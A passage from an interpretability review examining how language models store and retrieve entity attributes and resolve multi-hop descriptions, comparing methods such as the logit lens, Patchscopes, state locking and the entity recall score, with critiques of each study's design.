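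The decoders had never learned these facts, so Karvonen and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the decoders extract some information stored only in the source model. The comparison with an untrained decoder doesn't fully establish this, since training could also make a decoder better at guessing a plausible food or sport. Giving the trained decoder states from the unmodified model would measure that effect. The source models' fragile knowledge may also limit what any decoder could find in their states. They answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

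Trained decoders may still rely on words from the original text that survive in the hidden state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to the decoder paraphrasing the text near the inserted state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the decoder on questions about what the model will write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far.

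The clearest evidence that content can pass from a hidden state to a decoder comes from natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One part of the autoencoder describes a hidden state in words, and the other, trained together with it, tries to rebuild the state from the description.

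Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied these systems to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the version's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 percent.

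Surviving words can't explain this, because the same text led to three different answers. The decoder's general knowledge can't explain it either, because the same decoder read all three versions without being trained on any of them. However, the decoded word was one that fine-tuning had made relevant to the whole conversation, not an attribute of a named entity. An equivalent test of enrichment would train two copies of a model on different facts about the same people, run both on the same names, and read their hidden states with a decoder that had learned neither set of facts. If the answers matched each copy's facts, the attributes must have come from the hidden states.

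### Does the attribute rate avoid the problem?

The attribute rate is much less open to the objection that the fact comes from the decoder. It uses the logit lens, which doesn't pass the hidden state through any further attention or MLP layers that could look up a capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the lens as a patch into the model's last layer. If "Paris" is among the top tokens for the state at "France", the layers of the original run had already moved the state towards "Paris".

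The output matrix still contains some associations of its own. The score of a token $t$ is the product $w_t \cdot h$ of its output vector and the hidden state. Suppose that the state consists of the vector for "France", scaled by a positive number $\alpha$, plus a remainder $r$. The score for "Paris" is then

$$w_{\text{Paris}} \cdot h = \alpha\,(w_{\text{Paris}} \cdot w_{\text{France}}) + w_{\text{Paris}} \cdot r$$

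Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so the first term can be large even if no layer has retrieved the capital. Geva and colleagues' baseline, the attribute rate of the best single token embedding in the name, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Only the part of a rate above such a baseline is good evidence that the model has loaded attributes.

Words that survive from the source text can also raise the attribute rate, whether they come from the name or from earlier in the sentence. Removing the source text's words from the set before counting prevents most of this increase.

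Because the lens uses so little computation, it can miss attributes in the early layers. In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to recover a model's eventual next token from its intermediate states. From layer 10 on, inserting the state into a prompt made of repeated tokens worked better than projecting it onto the vocabulary, with a gain of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. The later layers that process the inserted state can improve the reading, but they also make it uncertain whether the answer came from the state or from the decoder.

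Varying the target layer is a compromise between the two methods. In GPT-J, the decoder has 25 layers left in which to add facts to a state inserted at layer 3, but only four if the state is inserted at layer 24. If "New York City" still appears after the late insertion, it is more likely to have come from the hidden state. If it doesn't appear, that is only weak evidence that the state lacks the fact, because placeholder contamination could also cause the failure.

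Li and colleagues suggest that the logit lens may be better for seeing how the original model resolved an entity given by a description. Finding "Liverpool" with the lens at the end of "the performer of Imagine" would be harder to credit to the decoder than extracting it with "The birthplace of x". Showing that the model uses the attribute would still require an intervention in the original prompt.

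## Whether the model can use an attribute that is decodable

Whether an attribute can be decoded from a hidden state depends on the researcher's method, so decoding it doesn't show that the model can use it. An attribute is available when the model can give it as an answer without processing the entity's state any further. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", "German" is available at layer 5 if the model still answers "German" when the state of the name is held fixed from that layer on.

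Information about an attribute can be present in the hidden state without the model being able to use it. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) traces wrong answers to two kinds of failure. In one, the early and middle MLPs add little information about the right answer to the subject's tokens. In the other, they add a significant amount, as they do when the model answers correctly, but attention fails to extract it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that three open-weight models encode more facts than they express, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. Sometimes a model internally ranked the right answer above the wrong ones but didn't write it once in 1,000 attempts.

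Whether the model uses a decodable attribute also depends on the token position. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They could decode the U.S. state (here, Texas) at both the city's token and the last token. Swapping in a different U.S. state at the city's token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token did so in at most 8 percent.

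### Extraction events in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues define an extraction event as an attention output at the last position whose top token is the model's eventual answer. At least one such event occurred in 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries and 76.7 percent of the GPT-J queries. In GPT-2, the share fell to 30.2 percent when the last position couldn't attend to the subject, and to 31.5 percent when it couldn't attend to the rest of the prompt. The second drop would be expected if the model needs the question to select the right attribute.

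At these events, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. The attribute rate counts only the top 50 tokens, so it would often miss the attribute that the model was about to use. Many individual ranks may be much better than the average, but the average still shows that an attribute can be usable without being prominent in the state.

The attention heads may also supply part of the answer. Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2 percent of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3 percent of GPT-J's. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". With such a head, the subject's state might only need to indicate that the text is about an iPod. Extraction prompts have a similar problem, since the decoder can contribute its own knowledge, but here the knowledge is already used in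 the original run.

Extraction events, in which the answer is the top token of an attention output, became up to 50 percent less frequent when attention received early subject states, so enrichment evidently helps extraction. But the frequency of these events does not measure how often the model answered correctly. GPT-2 reached the right answer without any extraction event in almost a third of the original queries.

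### Locking the entity's state

A more direct test is to stop a state from changing and check the model's answer. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries and froze the states of all tokens before the last one at a chosen layer, while the last token continued as normal. When they froze the states at about layer 15 or later, the models did about as well as usual. Because the frozen tokens included the words of the question, this shows when the whole context is ready, but not when the country's own state is.

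Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze only the entity. They call this locking, and it means copying the entity's state at one layer into all later layers:

$$h_e^{\ell'} \leftarrow h_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } \ell' > \ell$$

They lock all the tokens of the name together and let the other positions compute as usual. Starting from the bottom, they look for the first layer at which the model still gives its original, correct answer:

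$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \min\{\ell : M(P \mid \mathrm{lock}(h_e^{\ell})) = M(P)\}$$

Here $M(P)$ is the model's normal answer to the prompt $P$. For "Angela Merkel", locking too early might make the model continue with a generic word such as "The", while locking at a later layer brings back "German".

Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 prompts per model, all with single-token answers that the model got right. On average, the attribute became available at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. For some facts, it didn't become available until layer 15 or 20.

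Some features of the test favour early layers. It counts the first success, even if locking at the next layer would fail. Most prompts also put the relation before the entity, so the state at "Merkel" can draw on "mother tongue" and the model can prepare that one attribute. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of order, except that paths in Llama ended in later layers when the entity came first, but they had few entity-first prompts.

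A bigger concern is that both this study and Geva and colleagues' used CounterFact, which contains many facts that a model could guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, inspected the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model probably used heuristics for 510 of them, such as assuming that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. They also found 365 about facts so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised them. The two groups may overlap, so between 42 and 72 percent of the queries are doubtful examples of recall.

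Correct guesses could make attributes seem available earlier than they are. Saynova and colleagues found that guesses and heuristics depend heavily on late MLPs at the last position, whereas recalled facts depend more on middle MLPs at the subject. If the model produces a guess mostly at the last position, an early state that preserves little more than the name could be enough for a correct answer. Hochman and colleagues kept every prompt that the model answered correctly, so their averages may mix recalled facts with lucky guesses.

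### Minimal layer paths

Locking shows where the entity's processing can stop, but not whether all the earlier layers are necessary. To test this, Hochman and colleagues also ran each prompt with a different entity, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They passed Merkel's state through only some of the layers. At the skipped layers, they gave the other positions Gates's state instead. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary.

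They built each path step by step, always jumping as far ahead as possible without losing the right answer. In their illustration, Merkel's embedding can go straight into layer 4, and that layer's output into layer 8, but a jump from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English". The finished path is minimal, meaning that the model needs every layer on it, but it may not be the shortest because the search doesn't try every combination.

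The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. About 33 percent of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. In most cases, no single layer retrieves a fact, and the necessary layers needn't be adjacent. The number of steps also varied by relation. Retrieving a continent sometimes took fewer layers than retrieving a company's headquarters, but the order of the relations by number of steps differed between the two models.

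Hochman and colleagues then continued the search past the layer where the attribute first became available. They found a different working path for 80.1 percent of Llama's prompts and 82.7 percent of Qwen's. These paths were longer and ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked.

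This redundancy makes knockout experiments harder to interpret. If an attribute survives after researchers disable a layer, that layer may still contribute to it in a normal run, with other layers taking over only when it is disabled. However, it isn't clear that the models ever use the alternative paths without such an intervention. The method also affects where these paths end. When the skipped layers held Merkel's most recent state instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later, while the endpoints of the original paths barely changed.

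### Whether the final state is enough

In the locking test, the layers below the lock run normally. Later tokens can therefore read the entity's earlier states as well as the locked one. Hochman and colleagues checked how much the final state of each path could do by itself. The table gives the share of prompts, in percent, on which the model failed to give the right answer:

| Test | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative path |
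|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's state in all layers above the path | 99.5 | 95.0 | 99.4 | 94.4 |
| Final state above the path, another entity's state below | 44.5 | 76.6 | 56.1 | 76.9 |
| Final state in the path's layers and above, another entity's state in skipped layers | 34.5 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Final state in every layer | 37.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 78.7 |

Here, the primary path is the one that ends where the attribute first becomes available. Replacing the state above this point destroyed nearly every answer, so the model still needs to read the entity there. But the final state alone was not enough for 44.5 percent of the primary paths in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen, so Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model often needs earlier states along the path too. In a separate test, at least one path layer had to pass information directly to later tokens in 50.1 percent of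 Llama's primary paths and 63.8 percent of Qwen's.

These failure rates may exaggerate the problem, because the later tokens had also received information about Bill Gates from the lower layers. Putting Merkel's final state in every layer removes this conflicting information, and in Llama the failure rate fell to 37.0 percent. In Qwen it rose to 62.7 percent, perhaps because the early layers received a vector unlike any they normally process. So the failure rate for the final state alone is uncertain, but conflicting information doesn't explain all the failures.

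When an attribute is available as measured by locking, the entity therefore needs no more processing, but the model may still need information from more than one vector. An attribute-extraction prompt is a harder test in this respect because it inserts only one token's state from one layer, so it could fail on an attribute that is available in the original run.

About 15 percent of all paths also required correct information to leave the entity at layer 0. Hochman and colleagues hadn't expected this, since the model shouldn't have computed the attribute by then. The model may use the words of the name directly at later tokens, either to guess the answer or to look it up there.

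### Attributes without a decodable name

Hochman and colleagues used the identity prompt from Patchscopes to test whether an entity's name is also decodable when the model has an attribute available. The prompt lists entities with short descriptions that begin with the name, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with a placeholder. They inserted the state of the name's last token from each layer on the path into every target layer, and counted a success if any combination produced the full name.

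This worked for only 12.9 percent of the primary paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, although the attribute was available in all of them. It worked for 9.1 and 6.6 percent of the alternative paths. These rates are low even though trying every target layer makes accidental successes more likely. Hochman and colleagues conclude that factual recall often doesn't require an identifiable "identity state" that Patchscopes can read.

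The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the locking test kept the states of all the name's tokens, while the name test used only the last one. The model could answer a question about Angela Merkel with help from the state at "Angela", but the decoder had to recover "Angela" from the state at the end of "Merkel". The primary paths also end early, while Morand and colleagues recovered names best from middle layers, so the name may become decodable after the attribute becomes available.

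The recovery rate also depends heavily on the decoder. Morand and colleagues recovered up to 65 percent of names with their trained prompt vector. They used other models and names, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a rate of 12.9 percent can't be taken as the share of names that a state preserves. They also required an exact match, so "New York City" counted as a failure if the text said "NYC". Most of the failed outputs were close in meaning to the original name.

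Morand and colleagues' own results suggest a similar separation between names and attributes. In Phi-2, averaging the states of a name's tokens, or passing them through a trained linear layer, made the name easier to decode but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a linear map.

Experiments on Claude models also suggest that recall doesn't depend on a nameable entity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists one-step factual recall among the tasks a model can do without the small part of its hidden state from which it can report concepts. But that part can still affect recall. Swapping the France direction there for the China direction changed answers about France's capital, language and continent to match China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, most reliably for countries.

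Name decoding is therefore a poor precondition for enrichment, because the state may support correct answers about the entity even when the name isn't decodable. The model may still have identified the entity in such cases, since it could represent Merkel in a form that no name-decoding prompt can extract. However, an available attribute doesn't prove that the model has identified her, because a state that encodes only "German politician" would be enough to answer "German".

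### Early availability and the late attribute rate

Attributes become available well before the attribute rate peaks. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the rate rises through to the last layers. In LLaMA-7B, it starts to fall only after layer 25 of 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, the average attribute is available before layer 5. Because these are different models, the size of the gap is only a rough estimate.

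Part of the gap probably comes from the logit lens. In Gemma-3-4B, Zahedi and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian lens, the refined version from the Claude study. On prompts about US cities, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city's token from layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. For cities elsewhere, the logit lens typically found the country from layer 24. But swapping the country at layer 18 changed the answer to match the new country in 98 percent of pairs, so the model was already using information that the logit lens usually didn't show until six layers later.

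Locking tests one prompted attribute, while the rate requires many attributes to be among the top 50 tokens at once. An attribute can also be available before it is in the entity's state, if attention heads or later tokens can retrieve it from the entity's identity. Early availability therefore doesn't prove that enrichment is complete by layer 5.

An attribute that becomes decodable only in late layers may be unusable, because the model may have already finished reading the entity. Zahedi and colleagues call the point where this reading ends the handoff. In a prompt that asks for Russia's capital, replacing the state at "Russia" with one for Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but from layer 22 on the model still answered "Moscow". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that such replacements had no effect in roughly the top third of their models' layers. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) proposes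 that later tokens read an entity during a critical window, after which further refinement of its state no longer affects the answer.

A high attribute rate above the handoff is therefore weak evidence of what the model used, as is a low rate in the early layers that an attribute is missing. The rate is more relevant in the layers where later tokens read the entity. In GPT-2, these are the middle and upper layers, where the rate at the end of the name is already high, so Geva and colleagues' curve describes states the model was using.

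Researchers have to find the right layers separately for each model. Qwen3 8B took more layers than Llama 3.1 8B to make an attribute available and skipped more of them along the way. Choe and colleagues had found that early attention plays a larger part in many Qwen-2.5 models than in GPT models. This could be related, but neither study tested the connection. Locking the entity at each layer and replacing its state with another entity's would show where a particular model starts and stops being able to use it, and therefore which layers of its attribute-rate curve matter for the answer.

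## Finding the described entity by its name

The simplest test of first-hop resolution is to look for the bridge entity's name in the hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", this is the state at "Imagine". If a decoding method produces "John Lennon" from it, the model may have identified the performer. Two studies from 2024 ran this test on thousands of descriptions, one with the logit lens and one with Patchscopes, and both often found the name. But Lennon's name could also appear there as a fact about the song, even if the model did not use the word "performer".

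### The entity recall score

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured how strongly the state at the end of the description points to his name, and called this the entity recall score:

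$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2, \tau) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\big)_{e_2^{(0)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the prompt, $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the description after layer $\ell$, and $e_2^{(0)}$ is the first token of the bridge entity's name. The formula is the logit lens with the model's final normalisation. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the lens assigns to that token, so −2.3 corresponds to 10 percent and −6.9 to 0.1 percent.

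Using only the first token makes the score less specific, as it does when researchers check attributes this way. For the performer of Imagine, the token would be "John", which fits many other musicians. The University of Birmingham's name begins with a word that is already in one prompt's description of it, "the university founded by Joseph Chamberlain".

Yang and colleagues checked whether the score is related to identifying the entity. A description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" can be followed by a comma and the name "Stevie Wonder". The researchers changed the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the score, then measured the probability of the name's first token after the comma. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, the change raised this probability more often than chance. This evidence is indirect, because pushing a state towards a token could make the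 model more likely to write that token soon afterwards for other reasons.

### Replacing the source or the relation

A single score is hard to interpret, since "John" is a common word and may have a fairly high probability anywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the score for the same name in two prompts. The first, $\tau$, describes the bridge entity, and the second, $\tau'$, describes someone or something else. The test succeeds if

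$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2, \tau) > \mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2, \tau')$$

They made the second prompt in two ways. Entity substitution replaces the song, turning "the singer of 'Superstition'" into "the singer of 'Thriller'". If Stevie Wonder's score is higher in the original, the song's title affects his score. Relation substitution keeps the song but changes how the person is related to it, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If his score is still higher in the original, the difference must come from the words that relate him to the song.

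The researchers wrote up to four replacement relations for each kind of description and picked one at random for each prompt. Some examples are:

| Original description | Replacements |
|---|---|
| the author of a novel | a critic, a fan, the filmmaker or the main character of the novel |
| the singer of a song | a critic, a plagiarist or a rival of the song, or a singer covering it without permission |
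| a person's spouse | the person's father, mother, child or sibling |
| the country with a given capital | the country that does not have this city as its capital |

They applied both substitutions to 45,595 prompts built from Wikidata. The prompts cover 52 types of question, such as the birth city of a novel's author. If the descriptions had no effect on the score, the original would win about half the time. The table shows how often it won at the best layer, and for how many question types it won more than 80 percent of the time at that type's own best layer:

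| LLaMA-2 model | Source replaced | Relation replaced | Types above 80%, source replaced | Types above 80%, relation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 18 of 52 | 21 of 52 |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 25 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 34 of 52 | 38 of 52 |

Yang and colleagues describe this as substantial evidence for the first hop, which grows stronger with model size. Their summary figure of about 70 percent is easy to misread as the share of descriptions that the models resolved. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the prompts always respond to the change and the rest behave like coin flips. The original would then win in a fraction

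$$f = q + \frac{1 - q}{2}$$

of cases, so $q = 2f - 1$. By this rough calculation, replacing the source made a difference for 42 percent of the prompts in the 7B model and 56 percent in the 70B model. Replacing the relation made a difference for 26 and 52 percent. The test also ignores the size of the change. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise to 50 percent.

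The results varied widely by question type. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the original won in 97, 92 and 100 percent of cases in the three models with a different source, and in 87, 87 and 89 percent with a different relation. Eleven types were above 80 percent in all three models with either substitution. The 7B model exceeded 80 percent on 21 types but reached only 63 percent overall with a different relation, so the effect was probably weak or absent for many of the other types.

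### Decoding the name with a second prompt

Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity with Patchscopes, which can produce a whole name instead of one token. To build their queries, they chose bridge entities with many entries in Wikidata, then added one fact that leads to each entity and one that leads from it to an answer. This gave 82,020 two-hop queries.

They filtered the queries separately for each of six models. Besides applying the shortcut test with "The spouse of Imagine is", they removed queries that the model still answered correctly without the source, as in "The spouse of the performer is". This left 70,334 to 74,056 queries per model, from which they took two sets. The correct set has queries where the model answered both the full query and its first hop correctly, and the incorrect set has queries where it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the full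 query. They limited the number of queries per type of bridge entity, which left 172 to 656 correct cases and 202 to 595 incorrect ones per model.

They then inserted the state at the end of the source's name, "Imagine" in the example, into the identity prompt that Hochman and colleagues later reused. The prompt gives descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung as examples, and leads the model to name and describe the inserted entity. They inserted the state from each layer into every target layer, sampled three texts each time, and counted the bridge entity as decoded if any text was about it.

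| Model | Layers | Correct cases: decoded | Correct cases: mean first layer | Incorrect cases: decoded | Incorrect cases: mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

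Biran and colleagues conclude that the models usually resolve the first hop in early layers, at the end of the description. The bridge entity's name also became decodable at the last token of the prompt in many cases, but in every model this happened in later layers, on average, than at "Imagine". The researchers see this order as a sign that the model identifies Lennon first and then passes the information on.

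They also suggest that models fail on the full query partly because they resolve the first hop too late, which they later tested with back-patching. The decoding results give this idea only modest support. In four of the six models, the name appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in the incorrect cases than in the correct ones, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. In LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 8B, the name was almost equally decodable whether the answer was right or wrong. That could mean that these models tend to fail at the second hop, or that a decodable name is weak evidence of whether the model resolved the description.

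As in attribute extraction, counting a success at any target layer probably raises these percentages. For each query, a 32-layer model has 3,072 chances to mention the bridge entity (96 per source layer), and LLaMA 3 70B has 19,200. Counting this way also makes the first successful layer look earlier than it is.

Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with different questions and tested how much accidental mentions matter. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of the source's name at layer 4.4 on average in GPT-J and 4.6 in Llama 3 8B. When they kept just the 10 percent of texts most similar to the question, these averages rose only to 5.3 and 6.3, so accidental mentions don't seem to explain why the name appears so early. However, the averages depend on the questions, since Biran and colleagues found a mean of 8.9 for the same Llama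 model.

The prompt is still in use. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, applied it to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B while looking for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the answer. They asked two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, a patched state from Llama made the model write "Australia". They accept one success in several trials. They also note that entities from the prompt's examples can leak into the output, which they regard as harmless. That is reasonable for most bridge entities, but Syria would be an exception because the prompt names it.

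### Early with one method, late with the other

Both 2024 studies tested LLaMA-2 7B, but they found the bridge entity's name at different depths. With Patchscopes, the name first appeared around layer 9 on average. As measured by the entity recall score, the effect of replacing the source peaked in the last layer, and the effect of replacing the relation peaked at layer 20 of 32.

A name's first appearance naturally comes before the peak of a curve, but the methods also work best at different depths. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found two groups of successes. States from early layers produced the name when inserted into the second prompt. States from late layers produced it almost only when inserted after the final layer, which roughly amounts to applying the logit lens. The name could therefore be present early in a form that the lens can't decode.

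Alternatively, the early state may preserve little more than the words "performer" and "Imagine", in which case it was the second run that identified Lennon. The entity recall score avoids this problem.

But the late peak in the entity recall score is weak evidence of how the model found Lennon's spouse. In the last layer, the score is the log-probability that the model will write the name's first token next. Other tokens can no longer read the state by then, so a high score there can't show that the model used Lennon's identity to find his spouse. The relation test's peak at layer 20 is more informative about the original computation, though it too may come after later tokens have read most of the information they use.

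### Reading out whole names

The Entity Lens, from Morand and colleagues, is another way to read names that span several tokens. They had trained vectors to recover an entity's name from its last token, and the Entity Lens applies those vectors to any token in a text. The researchers insert the token's hidden state before the model's first layer, together with the vector for the layer it came from, and the model generates one name.

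They demonstrated the Entity Lens on Phi-2 with the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", the lens produced "City of Lights" from layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" from layer 11 and "Paris" from layer 26. At "landmark", it produced "iconic landmark" or just "landmark" until the last layer, where it produced "Eiffel Tower". The logit lens would be a poor substitute here because its top token at "iconic" in the last layer was only "E", while the Entity Lens gave "Eiffel Tower's iconic".

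The Entity Lens is useful for descriptions because it could tell "John Lennon" from "John Legend", while the entity recall score would treat all names that start with the same token alike. The lens's vectors are optimised to reproduce the words at which the state was taken, so the expected output at the end of "the performer of Imagine" is "Imagine". An output of "John Lennon" would be more striking, because the state would have to point to him strongly enough to override that tendency.

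The evidence so far is a handful of examples, with no measured success rate on descriptions. The lens gives only one name per state, so it could miss Lennon if the song's title were slightly more prominent. The Eiffel Tower appears only in the last layer, where the model is predicting what comes next. "The City of Lights iconic landmark, the Eiffel Tower" is a natural continuation, so the lens may have picked up a prediction that the model makes from the whole phrase without using the tower's identity for anything else. The inserted state also passes through every layer of the model again, which gives the second run more opportunity to identify the entity on its own than it has with most Patchscopes prompts.

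### The name is also an attribute of the source

If a model enriches the song's title in the usual way, John Lennon's name might be just as decodable at the end of "The release year of Imagine", a prompt that isn't about the performer.

This problem affects every two-hop query, because the bridge entity is always the object of a fact about the source. Biran and colleagues made the problem harder to avoid by keeping only queries whose first hop the model could answer, which guarantees that the model has learned to associate each source with its bridge entity.

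The identity prompt can make this problem worse. Given a state that encodes only the song, a model might well write "Imagine: Imagine is a song by John Lennon". Kim and colleagues would count this as a success because they accept the bridge entity's name anywhere in the text. Requiring the text to begin with Lennon's name would exclude it. The similarity filter that Liu and colleagues used wouldn't help, because a sentence about the song closely resembles the question. They also found that the answer entity was decodable at the end of the source's name about as early as the bridge entity. In the example, this would mean that Yoko Ono and Lennon both appear at "Imagine". A model could produce that pattern by resolving both hops early or just by recalling people connected with the song.

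The designs used so far differ in whether they deal with this:

| Design | What it tests | Separates the description from the song's own associations? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source or first relation | whether the model can guess the answer, Yoko Ono | no |
| Comparing correct and incorrect cases | whether the name is more decodable when the answer is right | no, both contain the full description |
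| Replacing the source | whether the name depends on "Imagine" | no |
| Replacing the relation | whether the name depends on "performer" | mostly |

The deletion filter guards well against shortcuts to Yoko Ono, but it doesn't test whether "Imagine" alone makes Lennon's name decodable.

A stricter filter has the same limitation. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, criticise the deletion filter for overlooking shortcuts that models learn when a source and an answer appear together in training data. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only queries whose source and answer never appeared in the same document. Nobody could apply the same rule to the source and the bridge entity, because a model normally learns the first fact from texts that mention both.

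They also ran the Patchscopes test on Mistral 7B and decoded country bridge entities more often than year bridge entities. The best models they tested, from 2024, answered over 80 percent of the queries with country bridges and about 6 percent of those with year bridges. Because the two results match, they suggest some connection between a decodable name and successful reasoning. But the results would also match if a person's country were a more prominent attribute than their year of birth, and countries are easier to mention by accident.

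Replacing the source can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the title, because it changes the title and everything associated with it. If "John" scores higher after "the performer of Imagine" than after "the performer of Thriller", the title alone could explain the difference. Replacing the relation is a better control because the song's associations stay the same in both prompts. The LLaMA-2 models scored 63 to 76 percent when the relation was replaced, which is therefore the best evidence in these studies that the description itself contributes to the name.

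The replacement relations are imperfect and could bias the result in either direction. Compared with "critic", "performer" could raise the scores of musicians' names in general without helping the model identify the right one. "A critic of" also introduces an unspecified person, while "the performer of" refers to a particular one, so the model has less reason to produce any name after "a critic of". Conversely, a model that handles negation badly might still recall Croatia after "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital". The test would then count a failure even if the model had resolved the original description.

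Combining the two substitutions would remove most of the general effect of the relation. Let $s$ be the entity recall score for "John":

$$\begin{aligned} D = {} & [\,s(\text{performer of Imagine}) - s(\text{critic of Imagine})\,] \\ & - [\,s(\text{performer of Thriller}) - s(\text{critic of Thriller})\,] \end{aligned}$$

If "performer" raised the names of all musicians and "Imagine" raised the names of everyone connected with it, the two effects would roughly add up and $D$ would be close to zero. A clearly positive $D$ would mean that "performer" raises "John" specifically when the song is Imagine. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had what they needed to calculate $D$ but compared the substitutions separately.

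Word order offers another control. If a prompt begins with "Imagine's performer", the title comes before the relation, so the rate at which Lennon's name can be decoded at the title measures the song's own contribution. One could compare this with the rate for "the performer of Imagine". Kim and colleagues' Korean and Japanese questions would allow the same comparison on a large scale, because the source comes before the relation in those languages.

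*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* used the logit lens to examine a model on queries in which the first relation follows the source, and found the bridge entity at the relation's token in layer 5, just before the second hop began. At an earlier stage of training, the answer became probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed, so the model could answer without it. Finding the name at a separate relation token is somewhat better evidence than finding it at the source, although attention could have copied it there along with the source's other attributes. Researchers can avoid relying on a name that the two entities share by looking for attributes of Lennon that don't belong to the song, such as Liverpool.

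## Finding the described entity by its attributes

The name of the performer of "Imagine", John Lennon, is also a fact about the song. Attributes he doesn't share with the song, such as his birthplace, Liverpool, are therefore better evidence than his name that a model has identified the performer.

A model may also be able to write an entity's name when it can't use the entity for anything else. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models on new facts, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new fact, but they correctly answered only about 30 percent of questions that build on it, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. In 25 to 56 percent of the errors, they gave the bridge entity itself, which would be "Japan" in this example.

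Shi then compared ways of changing the state at the end of the description. Training it so that the logit lens would produce the bridge entity's name left accuracy at 26 to 30 percent. Training it to resemble the state at the name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 percent. A state that resembles the one at "Japan" should also carry many of Japan's attributes, but this support is indirect because Shi compared whole hidden states and didn't test for attributes.

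Another advantage is that an entity has many attributes. *Back Attention* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B's scores for Mozart's mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold, on the prompt "Mozart's mother is". The two scores were close in every layer at "Mozart" and separated only at later tokens. The state at a name therefore seems to contain facts for several relations at once. If a model has identified Lennon from a description, several of his attributes should be decodable together, including ones not requested in the prompt.

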